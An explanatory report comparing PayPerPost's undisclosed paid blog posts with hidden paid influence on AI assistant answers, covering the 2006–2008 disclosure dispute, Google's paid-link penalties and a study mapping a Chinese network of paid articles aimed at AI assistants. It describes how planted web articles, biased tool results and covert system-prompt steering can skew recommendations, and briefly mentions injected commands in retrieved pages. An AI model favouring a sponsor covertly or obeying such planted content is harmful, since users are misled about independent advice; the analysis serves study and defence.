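# Undisclosed Paid Blog Posts (PayPerPost) as a Model for Hidden Commercial Influence on AI Answers

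## Paid blog posts and paid influence on AI answers

PayPerPost was an online marketplace that paid bloggers to write about advertisers' products. Ted Murphy, who ran an advertising agency in Florida, opened it in June 2006. Advertisers offered $5 or more per post, and bloggers picked which offers to accept. Advertisers could choose to pay only for favourable posts. At first the company let each blogger decide whether to tell readers about the money, but it dropped that policy in December 2006, as Fox News' *Bloggers must disclose paid posts, advertising broker says* reported at the time. The marketplace automated what Murphy had already been doing by e-mail through his BlogStar Network. BusinessWeek, as quoted in Writers Write's *New Site Offers to Pay Bloggers Per Post* (2006), dated that network to 2004. PayPerPost later renamed itself IZEA, and IZEA's *The History of Influencer Marketing*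 dates BlogStar to 2005 and a looser practice of rewarding message-board moderators to 2004.

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, in which a language model answers users' questions. Like a blogger, it can recommend a film or a camera, and someone who benefits from the recommendation might pay for it. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, illustrates the worry with an assistant that suggests a particular hotel chain while helping to plan a holiday. The traveller cannot tell whether the chain suits the trip or pays for each mention. How well paid blog posts serve as a model for this situation depends partly on the stage at which payment could influence an answer.

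### How an assistant builds an answer

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trains its models on text from the public internet, material from partner companies, and content provided by users, human trainers and researchers. The public text includes blogs, so a paid review on the open web can end up in the training data. OpenAI filters out spam, but a competent paid review doesn't look much like spam. *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes how a model learns to complete sentences such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Its early guesses are close to random, but after each round the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, and the predictions improve over millions of sentences. Later stages of training shape how the model behaves in conversation.

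When someone then types a question, the model receives it in a list of messages from different sources. The operator, the company that runs the product, has usually written the first messages, known as the system prompt. These standing instructions may set a tone, forbid certain topics or name the products the assistant is there to sell. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, divides such instructions into "system" messages, which come from OpenAI, and "developer" messages, which come from whoever has built an application on its models. Both outrank the user's instructions where they conflict. According to the Model Spec, users "may not be aware of any developer or system messages".

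Many questions need information that is newer or more specific than anything in the training data. To answer them, the assistant uses retrieval, which means it fetches web pages and gives them to the model. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT rewrites the question as one or more search queries, which it may send to outside search providers. It then looks at the results and may follow up with narrower queries. For example, if a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8, ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then for a particular compound. The answer may cite some of the pages.

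Web search is a tool, a program that the model can call while it works. The operator's instructions list the available tools. To use one, the model writes a message to the tool, the tool's reply is added to the conversation, and the model runs again with the reply as part of its input. Some tools connect to other businesses. For example, when a user asks for a restaurant table for two, ChatGPT can show free times from the booking services OpenTable and Resy or from the review site Yelp.

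The model uses all this to generate its answer one word (or part of a word) at a time. Usually several continuations are plausible and the choice among them is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. The user sees continuous prose, perhaps with links, which doesn't show how much the training data, the system prompt, a web page or a tool contributed to a given recommendation.

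### Where money can enter

The cheapest way for a sponsor (whoever pays to have a product shown, named or favoured) to start is to pay for articles that praise its product and place them on the web where an assistant's search is likely to find them. The operator receives no money and may not know about it. OpenAI instructs its models to give no authority to commands in retrieved text, so a line in a web page that tells the model to forward the user's e-mails should have no effect. But an article that ranks one brand of mattress above nine others contains no command, and it looks like the kind of evidence that retrieval is meant to supply. The same article may also end up in the training data of later models.

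Tools are a second route for paid influence. When an assistant queries a booking service or product catalogue, that service decides which items to return and in what order, and a sponsor could pay it for a better position. The model would then choose sensibly from a list already biased toward the sponsor.

The operator can also accept payment from sponsors. It could add a sentence favouring a sponsor to the system prompt, or train the preference into the model's weights, which would leave no written instruction to find. OpenAI's Model Spec bars its models from pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI" as a goal, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. Both are promises about intent, and the commitment on system messages covers only products that OpenAI runs itself,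 so other companies that build on its models are less restricted.

Finally, the operator can sell ad space beside the answer without changing the answer. This is the only entry point where the payment is meant to be visible. ChatGPT has carried such ads since February 2026, when OpenAI (2026) began testing them on its free and cheapest tiers and said that they do not influence answers. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that OpenAI places the ads through an auction system that interprets the conversation.

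In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) reviewed the public documentation of the main assistants as of May 2026. Operators that sold advertising described it as labelled and separate from the generated answer, and Qiu and Mei knew of no documented product that openly auctions places inside the text. Because companies choose what to publish, the review cannot rule out undisclosed arrangements. A major operator could be inserting paid sentences into its answers, but this is not a documented practice so far.

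Qiu and Mei also separate the cases by who is acting. An outside company may pay the platform, the platform may favour its own products without payment, or an outsider may manipulate web pages, prompts or product descriptions without the platform's help. These can look identical to the user, since in each case the answer leans towards a product, but the researchers assign them different remedies: disclosure for paid advertising, antitrust enforcement for self-preference and platform security for outside manipulation.

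In an AI system, the counterpart of the paid blogger depends on whom the advertiser pays. If a hotel pays an assistant's operator to favour it, the assistant is in the blogger's position. If the hotel instead pays for a flattering article that the assistant then repeats, the writer of the article is the paid blogger, and the assistant is closer to a reader who believed the post and passed it on.

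### Disclosure, optimisation and steering

A sponsored post is a blog post that an advertiser paid for, whether or not readers know. The Los Angeles Times article *Blogging for dollars raises questions of online ethics* describes how Colleen Caldwell, a software analyst in Florida, recommended the film *The Ultimate Gift* on her blog in 2007 without disclosing that she was paid $12 to do so. Her post was an undisclosed paid placement, meaning paid content that passes for independent opinion or information.

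Disclosure is a statement or label that tells the reader that a particular piece of content was paid for. Caldwell could have disclosed the payment by writing "The film's producers paid me $12 to write this" at the top of the post. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, wrote disclosure into its guidance in 2009. The Los Angeles Times' *Bloggers must now disclose if they got paid to write a review* (2009) quoted the requirement that bloggers who endorse a product "must disclose the material connections they share with the seller".

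A blanket disclosure is a general notice that some content on a site may be paid for, without identifying which. Caldwell's home page had a blue button linking to a statement through which she disclosed that money from marketers "may influence" what she wrote and that posts "may not always be identified as paid or sponsored content". A reader who clicked it learned that she sometimes took money, but not whether she had taken any for the film.

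Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, is the practice of writing and placing web content so that AI assistants cite or repeat it. An accounting-software firm might publish "The ten best accounting tools for small businesses", put its own product at the top, and hope that an assistant retrieves the page when someone asks which tools are best. GEO can be honest, as when a manufacturer sets out its specifications clearly on its own website so that assistants get them right. It starts to become undisclosed paid placement when the page is presented as an independent review.

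Steering means changing what a model says or recommends to favour a sponsor. The Model Spec gives a mild example in which an invented shop called Acme instructs its assistant not to bring up other stores and, if a customer asks about them, to "steer the conversation to Acme's products". OpenAI treats this as acceptable, and it is hard to object, since a customer who opens a chat window in Acme's shop can guess that the assistant favours Acme. The same instruction in a general-purpose assistant would be harder to defend, because users would have no reason to suspect that it favours a seller.

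How much steering has taken place is a question about a difference. Qiu and Mei define the commercial influence of an intervention π on a product x as

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

where u stands for the user's preferences and c for the context, such as the conversation so far. The left-hand term is the probability that the assistant recommends x, or the user selects it, when someone has made the intervention; the right-hand term is the same probability when nobody has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant names a certain hotel in 12 of 100 answers about Lisbon, and in 30 of 100 once its operator has added a line in the hotel's favour. The influence is 0.30 − 0.12, or 18 percentage points. The formula is silent on whether the change did the traveller any harm, and the researchers accept that some commercial influence helps people find what they want.

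The term on the right is hard to measure. An outsider who suspects an assistant of favouring the hotel can count how often it names the hotel, but usually has no access to the same assistant without the extra line. A paired test tries to solve this by asking the same question under two conditions that differ only in the suspected influence. Nobody could rerun Caldwell's week without the $12 either, but with a blog, an outsider could look for the payment.

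### What a fair comparison needs

Paid blogging is a useful precedent for paid influence on AI answers only if the two share certain features, one of which is a voice that people trust. Jason Calacanis, an entrepreneur and one of PayPerPost's loudest critics, wrote in 2006 that "the currency of blogging is authenticity and trust", a comment Writers Write included in a collection of reactions to the launch. If readers had expected bloggers to be salesmen, advertisers would have gained little from paying them beyond space on a page.

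The comparison with paid blog posts also requires that someone pay for the influence, which excludes many of the complaints people make about AI answers. A model may favour a famous brand simply because the brand appears often in its training data. That might be a defect, and smaller firms may lose business because of it, but we can learn little about it from paid blog posts.

The reader must also be unable to see the payment, as with Caldwell's film post. A labelled ad below a ChatGPT answer does not meet this condition if the label is clear and the ad does not affect the answer. It is more like an ordinary banner ad.

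The last requirement, and the easiest to forget, is that outsiders have a way to find the payment. Without it, a precedent can show how concealment starts but not how to expose it. Bloggers published their sponsored posts on the open web, so the BusinessWeek columnist Jon Fine could search for them when he looked into Murphy's business in 2006. He reported in *Polluting The Blogosphere* that bloggers often didn't disclose the arrangement. By January 2026, many ChatGPT users believed they were seeing paid placements in its responses, according to Schneier on Security, which called the speculation "rampant". But a user who suspects that a company paid for its brand to appear in an answer has no obvious way to check.

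PayPerPost counted 15,500 bloggers by March 2007, each of whom had a separate readership and decided whether to accept each offer. By contrast, a few companies run the most widely used AI assistants, and one change to a system prompt can apply to everyone who uses the product. Bloggers also knew about the fee, while a model that draws on a paid article may have nothing in its input to show that anyone paid for it.

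Every reader of a blog post sees the same words at the same address, so a sceptic can return to it a month later or send a colleague the link. An AI assistant writes a new answer each time, which varies by chance and with the user's location, and may also vary with whatever the product has stored about the user. If someone in San Francisco has told ChatGPT that they are vegan, their request for nearby restaurants may go to the search provider as "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". A neighbour who types the same words may trigger a different search and get an answer based on different pages.

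## How PayPerPost worked and why it changed its rules

Each PayPerPost deal began with a written offer that any registered blogger could read, which makes the deals easier to reconstruct than an AI assistant's answer. The company called an offer an "opportunity", which its users shortened to "opp". The advertiser set the topic, price, minimum word count and required links, and could also ask for photographs and prescribe a tone.

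### From offer to payment

*If you get this gig, please tell folks about it!* (2006), a blogger's copy of an Ad Age report from that October, describes an offer from BeerLiquors.com. The shop would pay $4 for at least 300 words about a gelatin shot in a plastic tube. The post had to link to the shop's site and keep a neutral tone, so a blogger could not criticize the product and still be paid. The shop paid PayPerPost $5 to list the offer, and PayPerPost took another 25% each time a blogger accepted.

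Bloggers scanned the list for offers their sites qualified for, and the best-paid ones filled up fastest. They wrote the posts in their own voice, which was much of what advertisers were buying. The Los Angeles Times gave the example of Derek Cisler, a corporate trainer in Missouri who usually blogged about NASCAR and the Green Bay Packers. A soap opera website paid him for a post in which he confessed to an old "Days of Our Lives" habit. A regular reader would have had trouble telling that post from an unpaid one in which he admitted to enjoying a Hugh Grant romantic comedy.

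PayPerPost then checked the finished post against the advertiser's requirements. Murphy told ClickZ, for *Paid Blogging Trend Hits a Nerve, Spurs Competition*, that the company rejected about 30% of posts. He didn't break the figure down by reason, so it could include posts rejected for missing links as well as for a lack of enthusiasm. Not every advertiser insisted on praise. Mark Seremet, co-founder of a printing service called Wallhogs, offered 100 bloggers $15 each and said he paid for criticism too, since "the vast majority of people will be positive anyway". He may well have been right, because bloggers who hope for more offers have a reason to be positive even without being told to.

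The post then had to stay online for 30 days before the blogger received the money through PayPal, according to Microsoft's short blog post *PayPerPost*. Bloggers could also cheat the advertiser. In the comments on Rowse's *PayPerPost* (2006), an early and uneasy assessment of the service, one advertiser complained that none of the ten posts he had bought appeared on a blog's front page and that he could reach them only through direct links. Those bloggers had apparently taken the fee while hiding the posts from their regular readers.

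### Prices and growth

At Murphy's earlier BlogStar Network, his staff negotiated each deal by hand for clients that included Red Lobster and Burger King. BlogStar paid a flat $5 or $10 a post, and Murphy said that "a couple thousand" bloggers had earned money through it, according to Farsetta's summary of BusinessWeek's column. In a 2005 invitation, BlogStar told bloggers that "we definitely appreciate more positive posts". With PayPerPost, advertisers could choose for each offer whether to require a positive post. PayPerPost also made paid posts available to small businesses that couldn't afford an agency, which Murphy described as one of its purposes in *Ted Murphy Interviewed by Eric Enge* (2008).

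By March 2007 most offers paid between $5 and $20, though a few reached $1,000. Small fees added up for people who wrote often. Colleen Caldwell, the blogger who took $12 for her post about *The Ultimate Gift*, had earned $7,743.54 in about eight months. Lynn Terry, a single mother in Tennessee, accepted 55 offers in one month, averaging $8 each. She calculated that five blogs with three paid posts a day on each would bring in nearly $3,600 a month.

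Brian Reilly wrote more than 400 paid posts between August and the end of 2006. In one week, advertisers had prompted 11 of the 22 posts on his blog, including one that urged readers to make a coupon site their "first stop" for holiday shopping. He averaged more than the limit of two paid posts a day that ClickZ reported. Presumably the limit was per blog, as Terry's calculation assumed, or the company introduced it after he started. Reilly had never made much from the Google ads on his site, and he said no reader had complained.

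Inflexion Partners, a Florida venture capital firm, led a $3 million round in October 2006, and Draper Fisher Jurvetson led another of $7 million the following June. DFJ Gotham (2007), one of the investors, reported that by then more than 6,500 advertisers had signed up and bloggers had earned money for over 125,000 posts. Murphy put revenue at hundreds of thousands of dollars a month.

The number of bloggers is harder to interpret. PayPerPost had 6,000 in October 2006 and 15,500 by March 2007. Rua (2007), in *IZEA*, counted more than 80,000 that November, and by June 2008 the company had reached 140,000. All these figures come from the company or its backers (Dan Rua ran Inflexion and sat on PayPerPost's board), and they probably include everyone who signed up. In late 2006 Murphy spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of registrations, which is hard to reconcile with 6,000 a few weeks earlier,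 and he conceded that there weren't enough offers for everyone. The 125,000 paid posts are a better measure of how much advertising reached blogs.

### The argument over paid posts

In March 2007 the Los Angeles Times described two offers made to bloggers. A drug rehabilitation clinic invited them to "write a fictional positive story of success with our treatment center" and stressed that the story had to be believable. A law firm seeking clients who had used a certain birth control patch wanted posts saying that the patch was killing and injuring young women, and told bloggers to "get creative, have fun with your post". Caldwell avoided the clinic's offer and called the law firm's "tacky". The newspaper did not report how many others accepted.

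Rua answered on his blog. According to an anonymous contributor's summary in Slashdot's *PayPerPost VC Defends Ethics of Paid Blogging* (2007), he did not deny the cases but called them exceptions. Only the clinic had asked for fiction, and the Los Angeles Times had not said that the claims about the patch were false. But the summary conflated the two offers, and several commenters concluded that the law firm had paid for lies.

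Rua was probably right about how often such offers appeared, since most of the offers that reporters described were for products such as printers, films and audiobooks. But that is a weak defence, because the marketplace reviewed posts before paying for them and could have turned such offers away. A woman deciding whether to stop using a contraceptive has more at stake than someone choosing a coupon site. She would also want to know that the warning came from a firm recruiting plaintiffs, even if it was entirely true.

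Most critics focused on the ordinary posts. Jon Fine, in his BusinessWeek column, granted that an undisclosed post on a little-read blog "isn't the most egregious thing out there". He still thought it far from honest, and objected that Murphy was turning an occasional practice into a system. TechCrunch, a widely read technology blog, focused on two rules, quoted in Writers Write's *PayPerPost Raises $3 Million*, that let advertisers require praise and let bloggers keep quiet about the payment. The two rules together are worse than either alone, because a reader who knows about the fee can discount the praise, and a blogger who hides the fee but is free to criticise may still give a fair review.

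Pete Blackshaw, a marketing executive and co-founder of the Word of Mouth Marketing Association, called the danger "over-grazing". The blogger and the advertiser share the gain from a paid post, while every blogger loses trust, including those who never took money. This argument holds even if every paid post is accurate, as long as readers become suspicious. Blackshaw acknowledged that the industry would need many tests to learn whether paid blogging persuaded anyone.

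Murphy's main defence was that bloggers would police themselves. He doubted that someone who really hated a product would praise it for $5, and he argued that most bloggers didn't see themselves as journalists and so didn't need journalists' rules. Caldwell made a similar point, saying, "My sister reads my blog and she would call me out." Friends and relatives who read a blog can discourage its author from lying, but they are less able to prevent concealment. Caldwell's sister could tell whether Caldwell liked a film, but not whether a marketing firm had sent Caldwell $12.

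Terry did not disclose every paid post, and she often disguised her affiliate links, which earn a blogger commission when readers buy something. Her reason was that "you get a higher conversion rate."

The defenders had a better case when they accused their critics of inconsistency. In *LA Times article on PayPerPost*, Reilly (2007) pointed out that Engadget, which Jason Calacanis's company had launched, did not disclose its writers' relationships with the makers of the products they covered. Affiliate marketing was a far larger business than paid blogging, and Rua (2008) complained that its biggest networks did not mention disclosure in their terms of service. Ingram (2007) had disliked the service while disclosure was optional, but thought in *PayPerPost* that the continuing attacks had become a "witch-hunt" once disclosure was compulsory. These are fair complaints about selective outrage,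 but they give readers no reason to welcome hidden payments.

Tim Draper, whose firm had invested in PayPerPost, compared sponsored posts with product placement in films and with GoTo.com, the search engine that pioneered paid results. The film comparison is weak, because audiences don't take the car a character drives as a recommendation from the director. The search comparison is stronger, but it is a reason to require disclosure. Murphy told Enge in 2008 that search engines had at first separated paid links from ordinary ones less clearly, and that labelling then became a standard everybody followed. He hoped the same would happen in blogging.

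### From optional to required disclosure

At the launch in 2006, Murphy said that bloggers should "be their own morality police". PayPerPost did not let advertisers forbid disclosure, but Status-Q reported that Toni Schneider, who signed up to investigate, found a $10 offer that specified "no mention of PayPerPost". Some advertisers were content to leave disclosure to chance. Mike Friedman, whose company had been a BlogStar client, reasoned that a large enough network would contain some bloggers who disclosed, some who partly disclosed and "others who go another way" (BusinessWeek, quoted in Adland's *Blogs really are like grassroot journalists*). He may have been right about the network, but disclosure on some blogs does not inform people reading the others.

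In October 2006 Murphy launched DisclosurePolicy.org, a website that generated disclosure statements for bloggers to post. It came with a blue badge with the words "I disclose", and PayPerPost planned to pay each of its bloggers $10 to adopt a policy.

On 18 December PayPerPost (2006) announced that bloggers must disclose from that day that they were sponsored, either in each paid post or in a prominent policy covering the whole site. A blogger who chose the site-wide policy could leave every sponsored post unmarked. The company raised its minimum price from $4 to $5 to cover the cost of the change, and predicted that it would "undoubtedly lose some marketers and bloggers".

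In MediaPost's *PayPerPost Orders Bloggers To Reveal Sponsorships*, Andy Sernovitz, president of the Word of Mouth Marketing Association, called this a "giant loophole". Under the new rule, a reader had to find the policy and then "guess which posts are honest". On a blog like Reilly's, where advertisers paid for 11 of the 22 posts in a week, a notice that some posts may be paid for gives readers reason to doubt all 22, including the 11 that nobody paid for. It doesn't help a reader judge the one post about the printer she is thinking of buying. If she reaches that post from a search engine, she may never see the notice.

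Murphy replied that no rule could anticipate every relationship between a company and a blogger, and that the association did not prescribe how members should disclose. Bloggers were free to label each post, and advertisers could ask them to. His first point barely applies to PayPerPost, which knew which posts advertisers had bought because it had approved and paid for each one. It is more reasonable for free samples, friendships and past employment, which are hard to define.

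About two months later the company introduced a small graphical button for individual posts. Readers who moved the mouse over it saw the advertiser's logo and an invitation to other bloggers to write about the product for money, so the disclosure was also an advertisement. MediaPost's *PayPerPost Beefs Up Disclosure Policies* reported that the company now required the button. Jim Nail, a director of the trade association, thought it could be enough if readers realised which posts were sponsored. The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis welcomed the button but considered it beside the point, because he thought an advertiser who pays for a blogger's voice owns it even when the post is labelled.

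It is doubtful that PayPerPost enforced a rule requiring disclosure in each post in 2007. Weeks after MediaPost's report, the Los Angeles Times wrote that participants could still choose how to disclose, and the only disclosure for Caldwell's film post was the button on her home page. Reilly agreed that March that a disclosure at the top of each post was "the way to go", and he was still correcting some of his own. In November, IZEA (2007), as the company by then called itself, announced a second marketplace, SocialSpark, that would require a badge inside every sponsored post. It called this an "unprecedented level of disclosure", which suggests that the older marketplace had not required the same.

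SocialSpark also required bloggers to mark every paid link as "no-follow", a tag used to tell search engines not to count the link as a recommendation. PayPerPost continued alongside it under looser rules. When Enge asked why the company hadn't converted the old marketplace, Murphy said that a sudden switch would probably have lost the company "a lot of customers", which evidently means that many of them did not want full transparency.

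### What moved the company

The best-documented pressure for disclosure came from large advertisers. In December 2006 Murphy told Fox News that the Fortune 500 companies he hoped to attract "were requiring disclosure anyway". As a chief executive courting those companies, he had a reason to say this, but ClickZ had reported before the change that Hewlett-Packard would pay only bloggers who disclosed, and that the Speed television channel had made the same demand. In 2008 Murphy told Enge that well-known brands feared a backlash if people discovered that a campaign was secretly paid for, and that clear rules protected them from it. By then SocialSpark was running campaigns for Dockers, Dirt Devil and Reader's Digest.

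Public criticism also mattered, by Murphy's account. He acknowledged the "controversy about disclosure" when he announced the first compulsory rule, and he later credited his critics with helping the company write SocialSpark's code of ethics. Pressure from critics is hard to separate from pressure from advertisers, because hostile bloggers were the people most likely to cause the backlash that advertisers feared.

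The Federal Trade Commission's influence is more a matter of inference. Its staff warned on 7 December 2006 that hidden sponsorship could be deceptive, and PayPerPost changed its rule eleven days later. The company clearly had the regulator in mind, because it told other marketers in its announcement that disclosure would reduce their "risk of future FTC scrutiny". But it also noted there that the commission had just declined to take formal action against word-of-mouth marketing. PayPerPost had begun promoting disclosure policies in October, so the warning may have hastened a change already under way.

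There is even less reason to credit the investors, who put in their first $3 million while disclosure was optional. There is also no sign that enough readers abandoned sponsored blogs to worry the company. Google's influence shows mainly in the rule on links. Rua wrote that the no-follow requirement guaranteed compliance with Google's guidelines, which paid links could otherwise breach.

The strongest of these pressures depended on the risk of exposure. A brand had reason to insist on disclosure if a suspicious blogger could find the undisclosed posts and embarrass it. Advertisers that cared only about traffic had much less to lose, and PayPerPost kept a marketplace open for them. If outsiders cannot tell that a recommendation in an AI answer was paid for, even a famous brand has less reason to ask for disclosure.

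### Life as IZEA

PayPerPost, Inc. became IZEA on 1 November 2007. The company said it needed a name to cover the several services it now owned, including an e-mail tool for bloggers and an annual blog award. ClickZ's *PayPerPost Latest to Randomly Pair Consonant, Vowels* suggested a less flattering motive and compared the change with Philip Morris becoming Altria. Both explanations could be true, and the marketplace kept the PayPerPost name. The new name did not placate everyone. When TechCrunch's founder, Mike Arrington, asked his readers whether the site should accept the company's advertising, they voted against it, according to *TechCrunch’s Social Responsibility*.

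The business survived the controversy. During the recession that followed, ClickZ's *Paid Blogging Outlives the Fad Phase* cited a report in which Forrester Research advised advertisers to pay bloggers and predicted that the practice was "here to stay", because bloggers wanted to be paid and marketers wanted to pay them. In 2009 IZEA opened a marketplace for sponsored messages on Twitter and ran a campaign for Kmart that, by its own account, featured many bloggers who had once criticised sponsored content. It later bought several competitors and listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange, and it now reports nearly four million transactions between marketers and the people they pay.

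Some early critics of PayPerPost later went into sponsored content themselves. In 2006, Pete Cashmore of the news site Mashable worried that PayPerPost would attract a "long-tail of unethical bloggers". According to IZEA, Mashable later began selling sponsored content to advertisers.

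## Paid articles written for search engines and AI assistants

Many PayPerPost advertisers cared more about getting a link in a sponsored post than about reaching the blog's readers. William Leake, who ran the search-marketing firm Apogee Search, estimated that the firm had spent tens of thousands of dollars on PayPerPost for its clients. He told Wired in late 2007 that the marketplace would need "a more powerful reason for its existence" than supplying links, according to a reprint of the article on the blog The Googlization of Everything (2008). Vendors now sell articles meant to influence AI assistants. This business resembles the old trade in links, but an assistant uses an article's words as well as its links.

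### How a paid link raised a page

Google's original ranking method treated a link from one page to another as a kind of citation. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, define the PageRank of a page A, to which pages T₁ to Tₙ link, as

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

Here C(T) is the number of links leaving page T, and d is a constant that Google's two founders usually set at 0.85. Each page passes on 85% of its rank, divided equally among the pages it links to, and every page also gets a small amount that doesn't depend on links. Because the ranks depend on one another, a computer repeats the calculation until they barely change.

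Brin and Page explain the formula through a "random surfer", who keeps clicking on links but sometimes gets bored and starts again on a random page. A page's rank is the probability that the surfer is there. (For these probabilities to add up to one, the first term should be (1 − d)/N, where N is the number of pages. The slip doesn't affect how a page divides its rank.)

Suppose a blog page has a rank of 0.02 and ten outgoing links. Each link passes on 0.85 × 0.02 / 10 = 0.0017. An advertiser that buys a post on twenty such pages gains 20 × 0.0017 = 0.034, which is more than the rank of any one of those pages. Ranks on the real web are far smaller, but the proportions are the same. At $10 a post, the bloggers' fees total $200, and the advertiser gains the rank even if nobody reads the posts.

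Google also associated the words of a link with the page it pointed to, so an advertiser that had bloggers link to it with the word "radiosurgery" could hope to appear in searches for that word. Google's browser toolbar showed a rough version of a site's PageRank, from 0 to 10, and PayPerPost's advertisers used this number to choose blogs.

### Google's response in 2007

In January 2007 Matt Cutts, who worked on search spam at Google, wrote that links in posts paid for through PayPerPost and similar services should not affect search engines. The simplest way to comply was the no-follow tag, which IZEA later made compulsory on SocialSpark. That April, Cutts asked the public to send in examples of paid links in *How to report paid links*. Google wanted to use the reports to measure how many paid links its software already detected and to develop better software, and its staff could also act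 on them directly.

Some site owners feared that a competitor would buy links to their site and then report them. Cutts replied that the reports did not feed directly into the ranking algorithms. Google could also ignore a bought link, or stop counting all links from the site that sold it, without penalising the linked page. In one example he gave, a Linux site linked to poker, pills and gambling. It displayed the words "Sponsored Links" as an image, perhaps so that software couldn't read them, but Google's algorithms had discounted the links anyway.

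By 1 December, when Google (2007) set out its position in full, it had received "thousands and thousands" of reports. It did not object to people buying links to attract visitors, but it wanted them "disclosed through a nofollow" or a similar device. Cutts's *Selling links that pass PageRank*, published the same day, showed paid posts about a radiation treatment for brain tumours. One blogger admitted never having heard of the treatment before, another presented a decades-old technique as a breakthrough, and a third misspelled the treatment's name throughout. None of the posts mentioned payment. Such posts could worsen a patient's search results for the treatment even if the patient never visited the blogs.

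The no-follow tag is a disclosure to search engines that ordinary readers don't see, so a blogger could satisfy Google's rule on links while hiding the fee from readers. A post could also open with "The manufacturer paid me to write this" and still pass search rank through its links. In *Paid posts should not affect search engines*, Cutts asked for both kinds of disclosure.

In October, Google had started lowering the toolbar scores of sites that sold links. Several large sites lost rank that month. Boulton (2007) reported in *Googles Reputation System Roils Web World* that Forbes.com and Engadget fell from 7 to 5. Cutts confirmed in Search Engine Journal's *Matt Cutts Confirms Paid Links & Google PageRank Update* that the change was primarily about selling links. In mid-November, Google cut many PayPerPost blogs to zero over a weekend, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *PayPerPost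 Sites Hit with PR0 Penalty* (2007). Wired wrote that thousands of bloggers were affected, while IZEA's *Google Goes After the Everyday Blogger* described them as "a fraction" of the network. Both can be right, since the network had about 100,000 members.

After Google lowered her PageRank, the score advertisers used to value a blog, a blogger who called herself Lisa told Wired that she had as many visitors as before but expected no more income from blogging. Advertisers had evidently been paying for her PageRank. The penalty does not seem to have affected where such blogs appeared in search results. In More Than Scratch The Surface's *Toolbar PageRank Penalty*, a blogger blamed two old sponsored posts for a drop in PageRank from 4 to 0, but the blog had kept its place in Google's results. Other site owners reported the same in Search Engine Roundtable's *PageRank Goes Down but Google Rankings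 Aren't Affected*.

Some advertisers apparently also became worried. Search Engine Roundtable's *Shopzilla Pays Bloggers $100 After 'PR' Issue* (2007) reported that Shopzilla, a shopping site, had offered a blogger $100 to remove a link it had previously paid for.

Ted Murphy accused Google of protecting its own advertising business and sparing well-connected sites such as TechCrunch. The second complaint had some basis. Search Engine Land's *The 2007 Paid Links War, In Review* (2007) noted that TechCrunch had apparently escaped any penalty and had only recently added the no-follow tag to posts thanking its sponsors. But Google had also lowered the scores of major newspapers, so it wasn't pursuing only small bloggers. Other search engines were less strict than Google implied. Ask.com did not object to paid links that were relevant and useful, and Microsoft called them "a gray area".

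IZEA told its bloggers that a contact inside Google had said Google was searching posts for phrases such as "PayPerPost". It advised them to leave the name out: "When you disclose thank the sponsor, not PPP." One of IZEA's programmers, who wrote about his job but had never accepted a sponsored post, had also lost his rank. If IZEA's account is accurate, Google's method was most likely to catch bloggers who openly named the marketplace and to miss those who disclosed nothing.

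IZEA also introduced RealRank, a measure based on a blog's traffic and influence, so that advertisers would not need Google's score. Google kept enforcing its rule long after the controversy over paid blogging had faded. Faull (2013), in *Following Interflora SEO punishment Google issues “a reminder about selling links”*, reported penalties against the florist Interflora and several British newspapers.

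### How researchers mapped a network of paid articles

A company that wants AI assistants to recommend its product can now pay a GEO vendor to write promotional articles and publish them through accounts the vendor controls. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped one such operation in China. The operation was hard to detect from outside because each article looked ordinary and the accounts showed no sign of working together. The researchers therefore started by ordering two articles from a vendor to promote a company they had made up. The articles appeared on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts text, and on 360kuai, a platform owned by the search company Qihoo 360. This gave the researchers two accounts that they knew published for money.

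A paid article has to name the client, even if it doesn't disclose the payment. The researchers used a language model to pick out likely client names from the titles of everything else the two accounts had published. They discarded famous brands and generic terms, which ordinary writers also use, and searched the platforms for the remaining names. Any account with one of these names in a title became a candidate.

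The researchers counted a candidate account as part of the network if it showed at least one of three signs of coordination: promoting several clients, sharing titles with another account promoting the same client, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They used names from accepted accounts to continue the search until they found few new accounts. They then used client names from Bilibili to extend the search to Baijiahao, the publishing platform of the search company Baidu.

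The search found 3,755 accounts. Tang and colleagues collected articles from about half of them, excluded a few genuine news outlets, and analysed the remaining 1,985 accounts, which had 466,357 inferred placements. They estimate that the search found about two thirds of the Bilibili accounts it could reach, so the network is probably larger.

The researchers paid for only two of the articles themselves and inferred that the rest were paid placements. Only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title. The researchers classified the rest by the wording of the title, with a trained classifier, or from the account's history. A human checker agreed with 89% of the labels in a sample of 153.

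The account rule achieved 92% precision in a test of 72 accounts. The checker judged 65 of them to belong to the network and 7 to be ordinary, and the rule accepted 5 of those 7. Accepting every account would have scored 90%, so the test is little help in estimating how many innocent accounts the network contains. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small to tell. Their evidence of coordination is stronger. On Bilibili, in the median case, another account promoted the same niche client in 61.5% of the weeks in which an account promoted it, compared with 29.4% when the researchers shifted the accounts' schedules at random.

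### Articles with almost no readers

The median network account on Bilibili had 9 followers. One account with 3 followers had published 915 articles for 44 clients. Colleen Caldwell's sister read her blog and might have objected to a false recommendation, but accounts like these have hardly anyone to notice one. On Baijiahao, by contrast, the median account had thousands of followers. Most of the Bilibili accounts seem to have been created for this work, since 68% of those outside the car trade began with a paid placement.

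The paid articles mostly promoted ordinary products and services. Consumer goods made up 36% of the placements for lesser-known clients, health products 17% and financial services 14%. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam had found that it mainly promoted gambling, pornography and other illicit trade. An article promoting a legal supplement can still badly mislead a reader with a liver complaint.

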